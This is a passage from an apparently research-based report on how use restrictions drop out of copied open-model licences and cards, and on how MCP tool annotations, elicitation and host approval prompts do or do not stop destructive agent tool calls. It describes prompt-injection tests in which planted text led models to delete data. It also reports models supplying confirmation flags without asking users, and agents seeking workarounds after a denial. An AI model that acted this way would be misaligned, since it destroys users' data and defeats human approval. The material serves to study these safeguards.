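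Some developers put restrictions in the licence instead of the model card. A behavioural-use licence lets anyone use and modify a model except for listed purposes. The best-known family is the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL). *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) found such licences on 12.1% of models, compared with 61.5% for open-source licences. It counts Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama among the models with behavioural-use licences. The wording of the clauses differs between licences, so a program cannot determine what a licence forbids from its type alone.

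The Gemma licence forbids using the model for sexually explicit content, including sexual chatbots. It also requires anyone who passes on Gemma, or a model derived from it, to give the recipient a copy of the licence. The table shows what happens to the ban over a typical series of copies.

| Stage | Where the ban should be | Who has to put it there |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | `license: gemma` in the card's header, with a link to the full terms | Google |
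| Fine-tune, which somebody has trained further on new data | The `license` and `base_model` fields of a new card, and a copy of the agreement | The person who publishes the fine-tune |
| Quantised copy, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory | The same fields in another new card, and another copy of the agreement | The person who converts the model |
| Re-upload under a different name | The same again | The person who uploads it |
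| Application | A licence or notice file beside the application's code, and the terms for its users | The application's developer |

The weights pass through every stage because nothing works without them, but the ban reaches the application only if four people in a row copy it. If the person who publishes the fine-tune enters `license: apache-2.0`, everyone after them can copy the card faithfully and still pass on a licence with no ban. A developer looking for a model for a sexual chatbot would then find nothing in the card against it.

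A single licence label can also leave out some of the terms. DeepSeek's distilled models, which learned to imitate a larger model, come under both the MIT licence and the licence of the base model they started from. Someone who copies only "MIT" has copied an accurate label but dropped the base model's licence.

### Measurements of licence drift

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, call this loss of obligations "licence drift". They collected records of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models, then searched GitHub for software that used the more popular models. They analysed the code to confirm that it called the model and did not just mention it, which left 136,375 repositories.

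Of the 362,424 links between a model and an application whose licences could be compared, 128,568 (35.5%) were in conflict. In 84.9% of the conflicts, the model had an AI-specific licence and the application had a permissive one, such as MIT or Apache-2.0, which sets few conditions. Only 0.4% of applications using models with AI-specific licences also had an AI-specific licence. For copyleft licences, which require derived works to keep the same terms, the equivalent figure was 25.3%.

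The 35.5% depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. The rate is 3.2% with the compatibility table from an EU licensing tool and 1.1% with one from an earlier study. Jewitt and colleagues attribute the difference to the older tables' lack of rules for AI-specific licences, which is a good reason to prefer the higher figure as a measure of lost use restrictions. But developers may license their own code under Apache-2.0 if they include the model's terms with it. The repository scanner can detect several licences in one place, but any copy of the terms that it missed would wrongly count as a conflict. The study therefore shows that applications rarely display the restrictions in a form that software can find, but not that a third of them break the law.

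Most conflicts had a simple remedy. In 86.4% of them, the developer could have chosen another licence that was compatible with the model's.

Drift begins before a model gets to an application. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and compared licences across 320,065 links between a model and one derived from it. The licence changed in 14.98% of them. If every link had that rate and changes were independent, the share of models that still had the original licence after three generations would be

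(1 − 0.1498)³ ≈ 0.61.

Most changes were from restrictive or commercial licences towards permissive and copyleft ones, though not every change weakens the terms. The Gemma licence changed most often to Apache-2.0 and MIT, neither of which restricts what people use a model for. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal enforcement.

Many models have no licence label to compare. In a sample of 317,133 language models, Ajibode and colleagues found that more than half of the licence fields were empty, as were more than half of the fields for how a model was derived. They trained a classifier to fill the gaps from each model's configuration file and tags. This revealed many more conflicts, because the number of licence histories they could trace rose from 60,965 to 131,356, but the share of incompatible licence patterns rose only from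 34.8% to 36.8%. The most common conflict was a non-commercial model that became a commercial one. In about a fifth of conflicts, an ordinary licence replaced AI-specific restrictions.

Permissive licences are a useful comparison because they require little more than copying a text. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, audited 4,077 models labelled MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause and found that 95.8% lacked the licence's full text. Among applications that used a model with both the text and a copyright notice, only 5.75% kept the notice. These licences don't ban any uses, so no safety rule was lost. But if developers seldom copy a short notice that doesn't hinder them, they probably won't take more care with a list of banned uses that might.

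### How complete the cards of copies are

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that 99.6% of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 had a card, but only 21.2% had a usage policy. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample. Neither the cards nor the licences mention this policy, and copying an entire Qwen repository does not copy it.

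Documentation also shrinks when developers adapt models. Laufer and colleagues found that a derived model's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, or roughly 5,000 characters shorter. About 30% of derived models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". A shorter card may be just as good if it links to the parent's, but the reader then depends on the link being correct and the parent staying online.

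Model cards for quantised copies vary, and some extend the original card, as *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) notes of a converted version of Llama 2. *Learning From the Best* (2026) advises people who publish such copies to name the source model, and suggests that hosting sites check for missing sections on limitations and intended use. Such a check could block an upload or warn the uploader, and no loader does either.

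### Inventories that software can read

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components and their licences. Two established formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now also cover AI. SPDX's AI profile represents models, datasets and the relationships between them. CycloneDX lists a model as a component with a licence and a history. Either format could carry the restriction in the Gemma example as structured data, alongside the model's limitations and intended uses.

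Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, tested how much of this information is available. They used an open-source generator to produce a CycloneDX inventory for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads.

| Field | Share of inventories that contain it |
|---|---|
| Fields the format requires | 100% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
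| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Description that is more than a placeholder | 0.22% |
| Intended use | 0% |

The generator probably caused the zero. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found intended use to be a recurring category in real model cards, so some of the 97,940 cards must have had it. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the generator extracts information may affect which fields appear. If so, the conversion dropped the statement of intended use and still produced a valid file. Copies did not always score lower than originals. Many of the 269 models with the top score, 68.7 out of 100, were quantised versions of well-known models.

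Existing checks mostly test form. Erfan and colleagues confirmed that every inventory was readable, had the expected structure and contained the required fields, but an inventory that lists no restrictions can pass the same test. Tools such as ModelGo and the prototype LicenseRec also look for conflicts between licences, but they rely on the licences that people declare. If a fine-tune of Gemma is labelled Apache-2.0 and has no link to its parent, these tools will find no conflict. Transformers needs `config.json` to load a model, but it doesn't need an inventory, so developers have to run any such check separately.

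### Terms that bind without being read

A legal term binds people whether or not their software reads it, so a lawyer might object that none of this matters much. If a company trains on a page despite a valid prohibition, using an old parser is unlikely to excuse it. Cloudflare's comment lines serve this purpose by declaring every restriction to be a reservation of rights under EU copyright law, which allows companies to mine published works unless the owner has reserved that right. Similarly, Google could take action against a sexual chatbot built on Gemma without proving that any program had understood the licence.

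The objection settles who should answer for a violation if the term is valid and the violator had notice of it. For models, both conditions are doubtful. US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a site links to without drawing the user's attention to them. Chae and colleagues argue that a policy missing from the model card may not give users even that much notice. Whether the ban is legally binding can therefore depend on whether the policy was copied along with the model, and the studies of drift found such copying unreliable. Someone who downloads a re-upload labelled Apache-2.0 may never have agreed to Gemma's terms, or had any reason to look for them.

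A usage policy can also conflict with the model's licence. Apache-2.0 grants broad rights without conditions on use, so a separate policy that withdraws some of those rights has a weak legal basis. Qwen's combination of the two has this problem. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects model weights. If it does not, a licence based on copyright has a weaker legal basis too.

Even a valid term can be enforced only after somebody detects a breach. The developer of an open model usually cannot monitor its use on other people's computers, unlike a company that runs its model on its own servers. A legal claim also does not help a downstream developer who would have respected the ban but never saw it. Copying the field that states the ban into the new model card would have prevented that breach.

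## How agent tools declare that they are dangerous

The warnings about an agent's tool are part of the tool's definition, unlike a model's usage policy, which is often in a separate file from the weights. A host that receives the tool therefore normally receives the warnings too. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) expresses these warnings as tool annotations, which have been in its specification since March 2025.

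### A tool definition and its four hints

A host asks a server for its tools with a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with a list of definitions. The definition of a file-deletion tool might look like this:

```
{ "name": "delete_file",
  "description": "Delete a file from the project folder",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "path": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["path"] },
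  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": true,
    "idempotentHint": true,
    "openWorldHint": false } }
```

The model uses the name, description and input schema to choose a tool and fill in its arguments. The annotations are for the host's code. The table combines the meanings and defaults from the Model Context Protocol schema with the maintainers' examples of what a host could do.

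| Hint | Meaning if true | Value if missing | What a host could do if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment. | false | Skip the confirmation. |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may destroy or overwrite something. If false, it only adds. | true | Warn the user before the call. |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect. | false | Retry after a failure. |
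| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with outside entities, as a web search does. | true | Check the output for untrusted content. |

A tool can be both destructive and idempotent. For example, deleting the same file twice does no more damage than deleting it once. *Annotations & input examples*, a page in the documentation of the Nuxt web framework, marks a tool that deletes user accounts as both. The destructive and idempotent hints apply only to tools that are not read-only, since a read-only tool changes nothing.

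A tool without annotations gets worst-case defaults, so it counts as able to modify and destroy things, unsafe to repeat, and open to the outside world. The specification's own `get_weather` example has no annotations, so a host that followed the defaults strictly would treat a weather lookup as potentially destructive.

The specification does not require hosts to take any of the actions in the last column. Model Context Protocol's page on tools recommends that hosts ask users to confirm operations, but does not require it. The page's only absolute requirement about annotations is that hosts consider them untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

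### The dispute over untrusted hints

That requirement came out of an argument during the original review, which the Model Context Protocol maintainers recount in their March 2026 blog post. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, thought the information would be very useful if hosts could trust it, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag" if they can't. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that hosts should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the display title, but was most concerned about the fields that describe what a tool does.

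The maintainers compromised by calling every annotation a hint. Hosts treat hints as untrusted by default, but each host may rely on them more if there is reason to trust the server.

A false hint is more dangerous when it makes a tool look safer than it is. If a server falsely marks a deletion tool as read-only, the host may skip a confirmation that the user needed. If it marks a harmless tool as destructive, the user only has to answer an unnecessary question. A host could therefore accept any server's hint that a tool is dangerous, but accept a hint that a tool is safe only from a trusted server.

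Hosmer's rule is just as cautious if the host ignores the hints and falls back on the defaults, because every tool from an untrusted server then counts as destructive. But if the host ignores the defaults too, it loses even the accurate warnings that untrusted servers send. The maintainers add that most hosts treat installing a server as a sufficient sign of trust. On those hosts, a user who installs a stranger's server has in effect decided to believe its hints.

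### Hints and contracts

Developers keep proposing new annotations, and five proposals were open in March 2026, including some for marking sensitive data. The maintainers suggested questions for judging them, including whether the proposed annotation is a hint or a contract. A hint informs a decision and remains useful even if some servers get it wrong. An annotation that is useful only if it is true is a contract, which the maintainers think belongs in the authorisation layer, the transport or the runtime.

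A hypothetical `noNetworkHint` could mark tools that never send data anywhere. If a host used it only to sort a menu, a false value would do little harm. If a hospital relied on it to keep patient records from being sent outside, a single mislabeled tool could leak them. The hospital needs a network control that blocks the traffic regardless of the hint.

The existing `readOnlyHint` does not clearly pass this test. It mainly lets a host skip a confirmation, which the maintainers say makes sense only if the host believes the hint. It works as a hint when a company runs its own servers and knows who wrote them, but for other servers it is close to a contract that nobody enforces.

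The maintainers also ask what a host would do differently because of the annotation. If no concrete action changes, the field probably does not belong in the protocol. Jonathan Hefner, a maintainer, objected to an early draft of one proposal, saying it was not clear how a host's behaviour would change.

Hints on a single tool cannot express the risk of combining it with other tools. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. An attacker can plant instructions in, say, a calendar event and trick the model into sending the private data out. The risk of a tool that searches emails therefore depends on what other tools the agent has. A host could use `openWorldHint` to detect a risky combination.

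The maintainers kept annotations optional so that writing a server would stay easy, and they accept that coverage is uneven as a result. They also report that developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmations as a hindrance and rely on sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, while companies want more annotations than currently exist.

### How many tools have annotations

The largest survey is in Trofimov and Novikov's *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026). They copied MCP's official registry on 27 July 2026 and found 18,688 distinct servers. About half had no remote address, and they left these out because studying them would have meant running their code. They sent an anonymous `tools/list` request to each of the other 9,234, and 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools. They recorded the four hints for each tool, distinguishing "false"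 from "missing", and did not call any tool.

At least one hint appeared on 74.0% of the tools. But a single publisher had supplied 44,227 of the tools, or 45.0%, and had set all four hints on every one. Without that publisher, the share with at least one hint falls to 52.8%. The most common combination of values (read-only, not destructive, idempotent and open-world) covers 39.9% of all tools but only 7.3% without the publisher, which apparently used a template. The presence of a hint is therefore weak evidence that somebody considered the tool. Making the hints compulsory might just lead more publishers to use templates.

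Other surveys found fewer annotations. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) randomly selected 400 registry servers that run on the user's own machine and tried to start each one once, without repairs or passwords; 195 started. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected the tools of 100 popular servers on GitHub.

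| Survey | Servers | Tools | Tools with annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trofimov and Novikov | Remote servers in the registry | 98,291 | 74.0%, or 52.8% without the largest publisher |
| Afsar | Random draw of local servers in the registry | 2,766 | 41.2% |
| Shi, Fu and colleagues | Popular servers on GitHub | 1,856 | 17.5% (325 tools) |

Afsar argues that hand-picked samples make the ecosystem look better than it is. In a set of 24 reference and popular servers, 58.5% of tools had annotations. But only 16 of those servers started, which is a small sample, and the popular servers on GitHub had the lowest share of all. Timing may explain part of the gap, since Shi, Fu and colleagues probably gathered their data some months earlier. A few servers with hundreds of tools can also shift any of these percentages. The surveys all found many tools without annotations, but they do not establish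 one rate for all of MCP.

In Afsar's sample, 72 servers annotated every tool, 122 annotated none, and no server annotated only some. A missing annotation therefore usually reflects a decision about the whole server, or no decision at all, and gives no information about the particular tool. Developers fill in the fields that a tool needs to work much more reliably. Afsar found no serious error in any of the 2,766 input schemas, and all 1,856 tools in the GitHub sample had a name, a description and a schema. Similarly, people who copy model files are more likely to include the configuration needed to load the model than the card that describes its limits.

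Example code may have contributed to the gaps. MCP's "Everything" server exists to demonstrate the protocol's features to developers. Until May 2026, more than a year after annotations entered the specification, only one of its 18 tools had any. *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* (olaservo, 2026) added the rest.

### Why the destructive hint seldom applies

Trofimov and Novikov found `destructiveHint` on 65.8% of tools, but on most of these it has no meaning. 52.8% of all tools combine it with `readOnlyHint: true`, and under the specification the destructive hint has no effect on a read-only tool. The hint applies on the other 12.9% (the figures are rounded). On only 3.1% of all tools does the hint both apply and indicate that the tool may destroy something. Excluding the dominant publisher barely changes these last two figures, to 11.7% and 3.2%.

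Tool developers can have a practical reason to set the redundant hint. *Set destructiveHint in tool annotations*, a change note by DaleSeo, describes a server that turns GraphQL operations into tools. In GraphQL, a language for requesting and changing data, queries read and mutations write. The server had marked queries as read-only and left out the destructive hint. DaleSeo wrote that OpenAI did not appear to follow the specification, which requires ignoring the missing hint on read-only tools, so the server now sets `destructiveHint: false` on every query. It also sets the hint to true on every mutation, so a mutation that only adds a comment gets the same warning as one that deletes an account.

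The 3.1% is also far below the share of tools that count as destructive under the specification, because tools without annotations count as well. Without the dominant publisher, 47.2% of tools have none of the four hints. Adding the 3.2% with an explicit warning gives

47.2% + 3.2% = 50.4%.

At least half of these tools therefore count as destructive, more than nine in ten of them only because of the specification's default. A host that asks for confirmation for all of them will ask about many harmless tools, such as weather lookups, and users may start approving everything. If the host asks only about tools with explicit warnings, it will ask about roughly 3% of tools and miss every dangerous one whose author left out the hints.

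### A default that the host has to apply

A default in the specification does not put a value into the message. If the server's author leaves out `destructiveHint`, the host's code receives no value for it. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for the official C# library, gives the field the type `bool?`, which can be true, false or null. In the TypeScript library the field is optional too. The host's developer has to write the code that turns a missing value into "true", and it is easy to write code that does the opposite. Here are two possible checks in JavaScript:

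```
A: if (hints.destructiveHint) askUser();
B: if (!hints.readOnlyHint && hints.destructiveHint !== false) askUser();
```

JavaScript treats a missing value as false in a condition like the one in check A, so the two checks give different results.

| Hints on the tool | Check A | Check B |
|---|---|---|
| `destructiveHint: true` | Asks | Asks |
| None | Does not ask | Asks |
| `destructiveHint: false` | Does not ask | Does not ask |
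| `readOnlyHint: true` and `destructiveHint: true` | Asks | Does not ask |

Check A looks natural and works on every tool whose author set the hint to true, so a developer who tests it with a well-annotated server will see nothing wrong. On a deletion tool without annotations, it fails open without warning. Check B follows the specification, but it handles the contradictory tool in the last row safely only if the server is trustworthy and its author made no mistake. A cautious host could ask for confirmation in that case too.

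A host that never reads the hints performs neither check. As Yao and colleagues put it, an annotation protects a user only if it causes the host to prompt them, and the same is true of the default that applies when an annotation is missing.

### Descriptions that disagree with the code

Even a host that applies every hint correctly depends on the tool's author having described the tool accurately. No survey here compares the four hints with what tools do, but Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared the written descriptions that models read with the tools' code. They extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. For each tool with a usable description, a program collected its code, including the functions it calls, and a language model compared that code with the description.

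The model's answers depended on how the researchers worded the question. When they asked whether a description matched the code, the model missed many mismatches, and when they asked whether the two conflicted, it reported conflicts that did not exist. They therefore asked both questions and had the model resolve any disagreement between its answers in a third step.

This method found inconsistencies in 1,907 tools, or 9.93% of the total, and 35% of servers had at least one. The researchers checked 200 flagged tools and 200 cleared tools by hand and found 8 false alarms and 5 missed cases. Since the method had cleared about 15,000 tools, a miss rate of 5 in 200 would put the true number of inconsistent tools nearer 2,200.

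The most common problem, at 35.4% of cases, was a description of something the code did not do. One tool submits orders to a currency exchange called MAX. According to its description, a confirmation prompt "requires explicit user approval before execution", but the code submits the order immediately. A model given this description may call the tool more freely because the description implies that the user can still refuse.

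In another 24.8% of cases, the description left out side effects. One tool offers to convert a "local" PDF file but uploads it to an outside service. Another saves generated code to a file and also changes the file's permissions. Some developers may intend to deceive, but Shi, Zhang and colleagues point out that a description can also become wrong when a developer changes the code without updating the description. Hints could go out of date in the same way. If a developer adds logging to a read-only tool without updating its hint, a host may keep skipping the confirmation.

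Descriptions are also a poor substitute for missing hints. In the GitHub sample, Shi, Fu and colleagues found that 65% of descriptions stated only the tool's basic function, and 7% mentioned security restrictions or how to avoid misuse.

### Private warnings in the _meta field

An author who needs a warning that the four hints do not cover can put it in `_meta`, a field for additional metadata. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) specifies the format of its keys. A key may have a prefix, which should be a reversed domain name, so that two companies do not use the same key for different things. The project reserves some prefixes for itself, including `io.modelcontextprotocol/`. A bank with the domain example.com could add this to a payment tool:

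`"_meta": { "com.example/needs-second-approver": true }`

If the bank also writes the host, its developers can make the host wait for a second person to approve the payment. The maintainers recommend `_meta` when one organisation controls both the server and the host, and for trying out an idea before proposing it as an annotation. But they warn that off-the-shelf hosts "won't read a key they've never heard of". If an employee connects the same server to an ordinary host, the host ignores the key without warning the employee.

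Inventing an annotation called `secondApproverHint` would not help the bank either, because the official Model Context Protocol library for TypeScript discards unknown annotations. The schema does allow any key in `_meta`, so a host can find and report an unfamiliar key there if its developer has thought to check.

MCP is stricter about other unfamiliar values. Every result from a server has a `resultType`, such as `complete` or `input_required`, and a host must treat a result of an unrecognised type as invalid. The host needs the type to interpret the result, but it can run the bank's payment tool without understanding the second-approver key. The tool schema has no must-understand flag that the bank could set to prevent this.

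## Human approval that depends on what the host supports

Even if the host does not understand a server's warning, the server can send the user a question through the host, which MCP calls elicitation. A bank could use this to require the user's approval before its tool makes a payment, however the host handles annotations. But only the host can display the question, so this safeguard also depends on the host supporting elicitation.

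### Two places to ask

A person can stop a destructive call either when the host shows its own prompt before sending the call, or when the server holds the call and asks the person through elicitation. Under Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), elicitation for a tool that deletes a database would work as follows.

1. The host sends the call with a list of its capabilities. A host that can relay questions must include `elicitation` in the list.
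2. The server finds `elicitation` in the list. It leaves the database alone and returns a result of type `input_required`, which contains the question and a description of the form to show.
3. The host shows the form and names the server that is asking.
4. The user accepts, declines or closes the form.
5. The host sends the call again, this time with the user's answer.
6. The server drops the database only if the user accepted.

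The first call ends before the user sees the question. If the host loses the question or never sends the call again, the database stays intact. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists this design among the changes in the revision of 28 July 2026. Before that, a server sent its question while the call was still running, and its code could carry on if the question failed.

### What the specification leaves open

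A server must not send a question to a host that has not declared elicitation, so the server's author has to decide what happens on such hosts. The official Python library has a function, `check_client_capability`, that reads the host's declaration. In outline, the author then writes something like this:

```
if host_can_relay_questions:
    ask the user
else:
    option A: drop the database
    option B: drop it if the model sent confirm=true
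    option C: return an error and do nothing
```

Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires servers to handle a host that fails to process a question, but does not specify whether they should proceed or refuse. The July revision narrows this gap. If a request requires a capability that the host has not declared, the server must now return an error listing what is missing, which amounts to option C. But the server's author decides whether confirmation is required, and one who regards it as a courtesy can choose option A and still comply.

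The rules for hosts are just as loose, since the specification only recommends an approval prompt. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) points out that the specification also states that the protocol cannot enforce its principles on consent.

A program between the user and the server can also make the declaration false. The Agent Client Protocol connects code editors to agents, which may pass a server's questions on to the editor. In MCP, an empty `elicitation` entry means that the host can show forms, but in the Agent Client Protocol it means that the editor supports no questions. An agent that copied the editor's entry unchanged would therefore declare support for forms that the editor cannot show, which the Agent Client Protocol forbids. Under the July design, this mistake would leave the server waiting for an answer, so the tool would stop working but not delete anything.

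### The database that nobody asked about

The database server that Yao and colleagues found in the official registry uses option A. The table shows what happens when it runs on four hosts with default settings, and what would happen if it used option C instead.

| Host | Prompts before the call | Relays questions | Result with option A | Result with option C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VS Code | Yes | Yes | The user answers twice. | The user answers twice. |
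| Gemini CLI | Yes | No | The user answers the host's prompt. | The user approves, and the server refuses anyway. |
| Goose | No | Yes | The user answers the server's question. | The user answers the server's question. |
| Cline | No | No | The tool drops the database without asking. | The server refuses. |

On Cline, both programs work as their developers intended. Some server authors choose option A because they expect the host to ask. Yao and colleagues quote the notes for a QGIS server, a mapping program, which skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". A server for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines, also proceeds by default when it cannot ask.

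The QGIS author's assumption is correct for VS Code but wrong for Cline, and the server cannot detect whether a host has already prompted the user. Most requests include the host's name, but nothing verifies it, and MCP's guidance is that servers should not base security decisions on it. Hosts also cannot detect whether the server will prompt the user, because a tool's definition has no field for this.

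### How servers confirm destructive tools

To find out how common each behaviour is, Yao and colleagues sampled 1,000 GitHub repositories from the official registry, taking the 200 with the most stars and 800 at random from the other 17,354 that qualified. They counted a tool as destructive if it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. A program flagged candidates, and two language models labelled 366 of these from the source code, with a third model settling disagreements. That left 269 destructive tools, which they sorted into five tiers.

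| Tier | What the server does by default | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing | 70% |
| T1 | Sets the destructive annotation but never asks | 20% |
| T2 | Accepts a confirmation that the model can supply | 8.9% |
| T3 | Asks the user if the host can relay the question, and otherwise proceeds | 0.2% |
| T4 | Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

An estimated 90% of destructive tools (95% interval: 82% to 95%) therefore have no server-side confirmation. The split between the top two rows is much less certain, since the interval for T0 alone is 43% to 88%.

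The estimate includes a large correction for destructive tools that the researchers' program missed. When they listed every tool in 40 of the repositories, they found that the program had failed to flag 265 of 319 destructive tools, all of them in the first three tiers. If any one of those 40 repositories is left out, the 90% figure stays between 87% and 91%. Two people checked the models' labels for 60 tools and agreed with the tier for 58. They disagreed more with the models about which tools are destructive, because the models had included some reversible actions, such as renaming a project.

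Only 36 of the 1,000 repositories mention elicitation, and 168 tools in 19 repositories use it by default before a destructive action. On a host that cannot relay the question, 30 of these tools proceed (option A), 100 fall back to a flag that the model can set (option B) and 38 refuse (option C). So 130 of the 168 tools (77%) can run without a person's answer, even though their authors wrote a question to get one. A few authors with many tools could shift that percentage, but 13 of the 19 repositories have at least one such tool.

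### What hosts do by default

Yao and colleagues read the code of 41 open-source hosts, of which 25 are applications and 16 are software kits for building agents. Thirty-two hosts, including all 16 kits, have no default approval step. The 7 that prompt for approval are all applications. These 39 hosts disregard the destructive hint. The other two are Codex CLI, which decides from the annotations, and Qwen Code, which leaves the decision to a language model.

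Twelve of the kits let a developer add an approval step, through either a dedicated option or a hook that runs before each call. The step is optional, and a developer who follows the minimal example in the documentation gets an agent that never asks for approval.

Of the 32 hosts without an approval step, only 6 show a server's questions to the user by default, so relayed questions make up for little of the missing approval. On the other 26, a tool written with option A runs ordinary destructive calls without any approval.

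Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, covered far more software in less detail. They collected 1,723 applications from GitHub and had a language model classify each one from a selection of its files. In 37.2% of the applications, the code contains a step that blocks a tool call until the user approves it. More, 77.2%, let the user switch servers or tools on and off in advance, after which an enabled tool runs without further approval. A fifth have neither control. Logging is more common still, at 90.8%. For example, the chat program NextChat logs each tool call and then runs it, so an operator could discover an unwanted deletion but not prevent it.

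The 37.2% is close to the 32% in Yao and colleagues' study, where 8 of 25 applications, counting Codex CLI, ask the user under fixed rules. But the two figures measure different things, because Majeed and colleagues looked for an approval step anywhere in the files they examined, while Yao and colleagues followed the default path. Majeed and colleagues describe the desktop assistant 5ire as asking before each call, with the choices always, never and once, whereas Yao and colleagues found no approval step in its default setup. The prompt may be off by default, or the developers may have changed it between the versions the two studies examined.

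### What happened in live runs

Reading code can mislead, so Yao and colleagues also tested some of the hosts with their note-deleting server. They built three versions: one with only the destructive annotation, one that deletes only if the user confirms through elicitation, and one that requires the model to send `confirm=true`.

The elicitation version never deleted a note. Five hosts had deleted the note without asking under the annotation-only version. Four of them did not declare support for elicitation, so the server refused the deletion. The fifth, fast-agent, showed the user a form. Codex CLI and Crush prompted the user before any call reached the server, and Codex CLI refused the call when nobody was present to answer.

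The `confirm` flag gave little protection. When a user asked for a deletion, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash sent `confirm=true` on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server asked for it and without consulting the user. The researchers then planted text telling the model to delete a second note. Each row of the table covers 400 runs across five inexpensive models and four kits.

| Test server | Planted deletions that models attempted | Deletions that succeeded |
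|---|---|---|
| Annotation only | 180 | 180 |
| Flag, which the planted text did not mention | 169 | 127 |
| Flag, which the planted text mentioned | 175 | 172 |

The models deleted the second note in 479 of the 1,200 runs. The number of deletions varied little between kits, from 105 to 126 on each, but varied widely between models. GPT-4o-mini deleted the note in 215 of its 240 runs, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in none. More capable models might delete the note less often, but these runs did not include any.

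### What changing one side would achieve

Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each of the 25 host applications and found that the default settings do not force a human decision in 60.7% of pairs. This is almost entirely because 16 of the 25 hosts (64%) have no approval step. Servers that ask for confirmation or refuse the request lower the figure by only about three points.

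The researchers then calculated what three changes would do. "Harmless tools" in the table are those that their program flagged as possibly destructive but the models judged not destructive.

| Defaults | Destructive tools that run unapproved | Destructive tools that the server refuses to run | Harmless tools that the user has to approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they are | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
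| Every host prompts unless a tool is marked safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every server refuses when it cannot ask | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Universal elicitation would achieve little because so few tools include a question to relay. Prompting for every tool not marked read-only or non-destructive would achieve the most without blocking work, and the specification's default implies this behavior. The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools that their developers marked as safe. Hosts could catch some of these by skipping the prompt only for read-only tools, though this would add still more prompts. The 5.4% is somewhat optimistic, since including the destructive tools that the program failed to flag raises the figure for all 41 hosts to at least 10.6%.

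The refusals in the last row result from the hosts' limits. Eighteen of the 25 applications (72%) do not relay questions by default. Six of those 18, including Gemini CLI and Zed, do prompt the user, so the server would refuse a call that the user had just approved. Refusal also may not stop the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another way when a user denies permission. An agent that also has a command line could try to drop the database from there.

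All these percentages count pairs of hosts and tools, not calls or users, so a niche application has the same weight as VS Code. They also depend on which hosts are in the list. When Yao and colleagues added seven closed-source applications, among them Claude Code and Cursor, the unapproved share fell from 60.7% to 47.5%. The ranking of the three changes is more reliable than the exact figures because few tools elicit and many hosts neither prompt nor relay, which would probably remain true with a different list.

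### Prompt fatigue

Yao and colleagues recorded whether a prompt exists but not whether anyone reads it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. In a test with dangerous commands, people blocked 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), while an automatic classifier blocked 937 (89%), according to Hyrax, a software vendor that summarised Anthropic's results. The share that people blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish this comparison,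 because it was making the classifier the default on several of its plans.

People also approve unwanted actions when they are fresh. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had volunteers from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved 96 of the 238 excessive ones (40.3%), and 12 of them let the agent permanently delete an old timesheet. Another 35 people set their own rules in advance. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Fewer prompts therefore do not guarantee more careful answers. The participants had no real files or money at stake, though, and some of the excessive actions, such as calling the airport to confirm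 a flight, may have seemed helpful.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters for the counterfactuals. Let u be the share of destructive tools that run unapproved, r the share that servers refuse, and a the probability that a user approves a call they did not want. If unwanted calls were spread evenly over the pairs, the share that goes through would be

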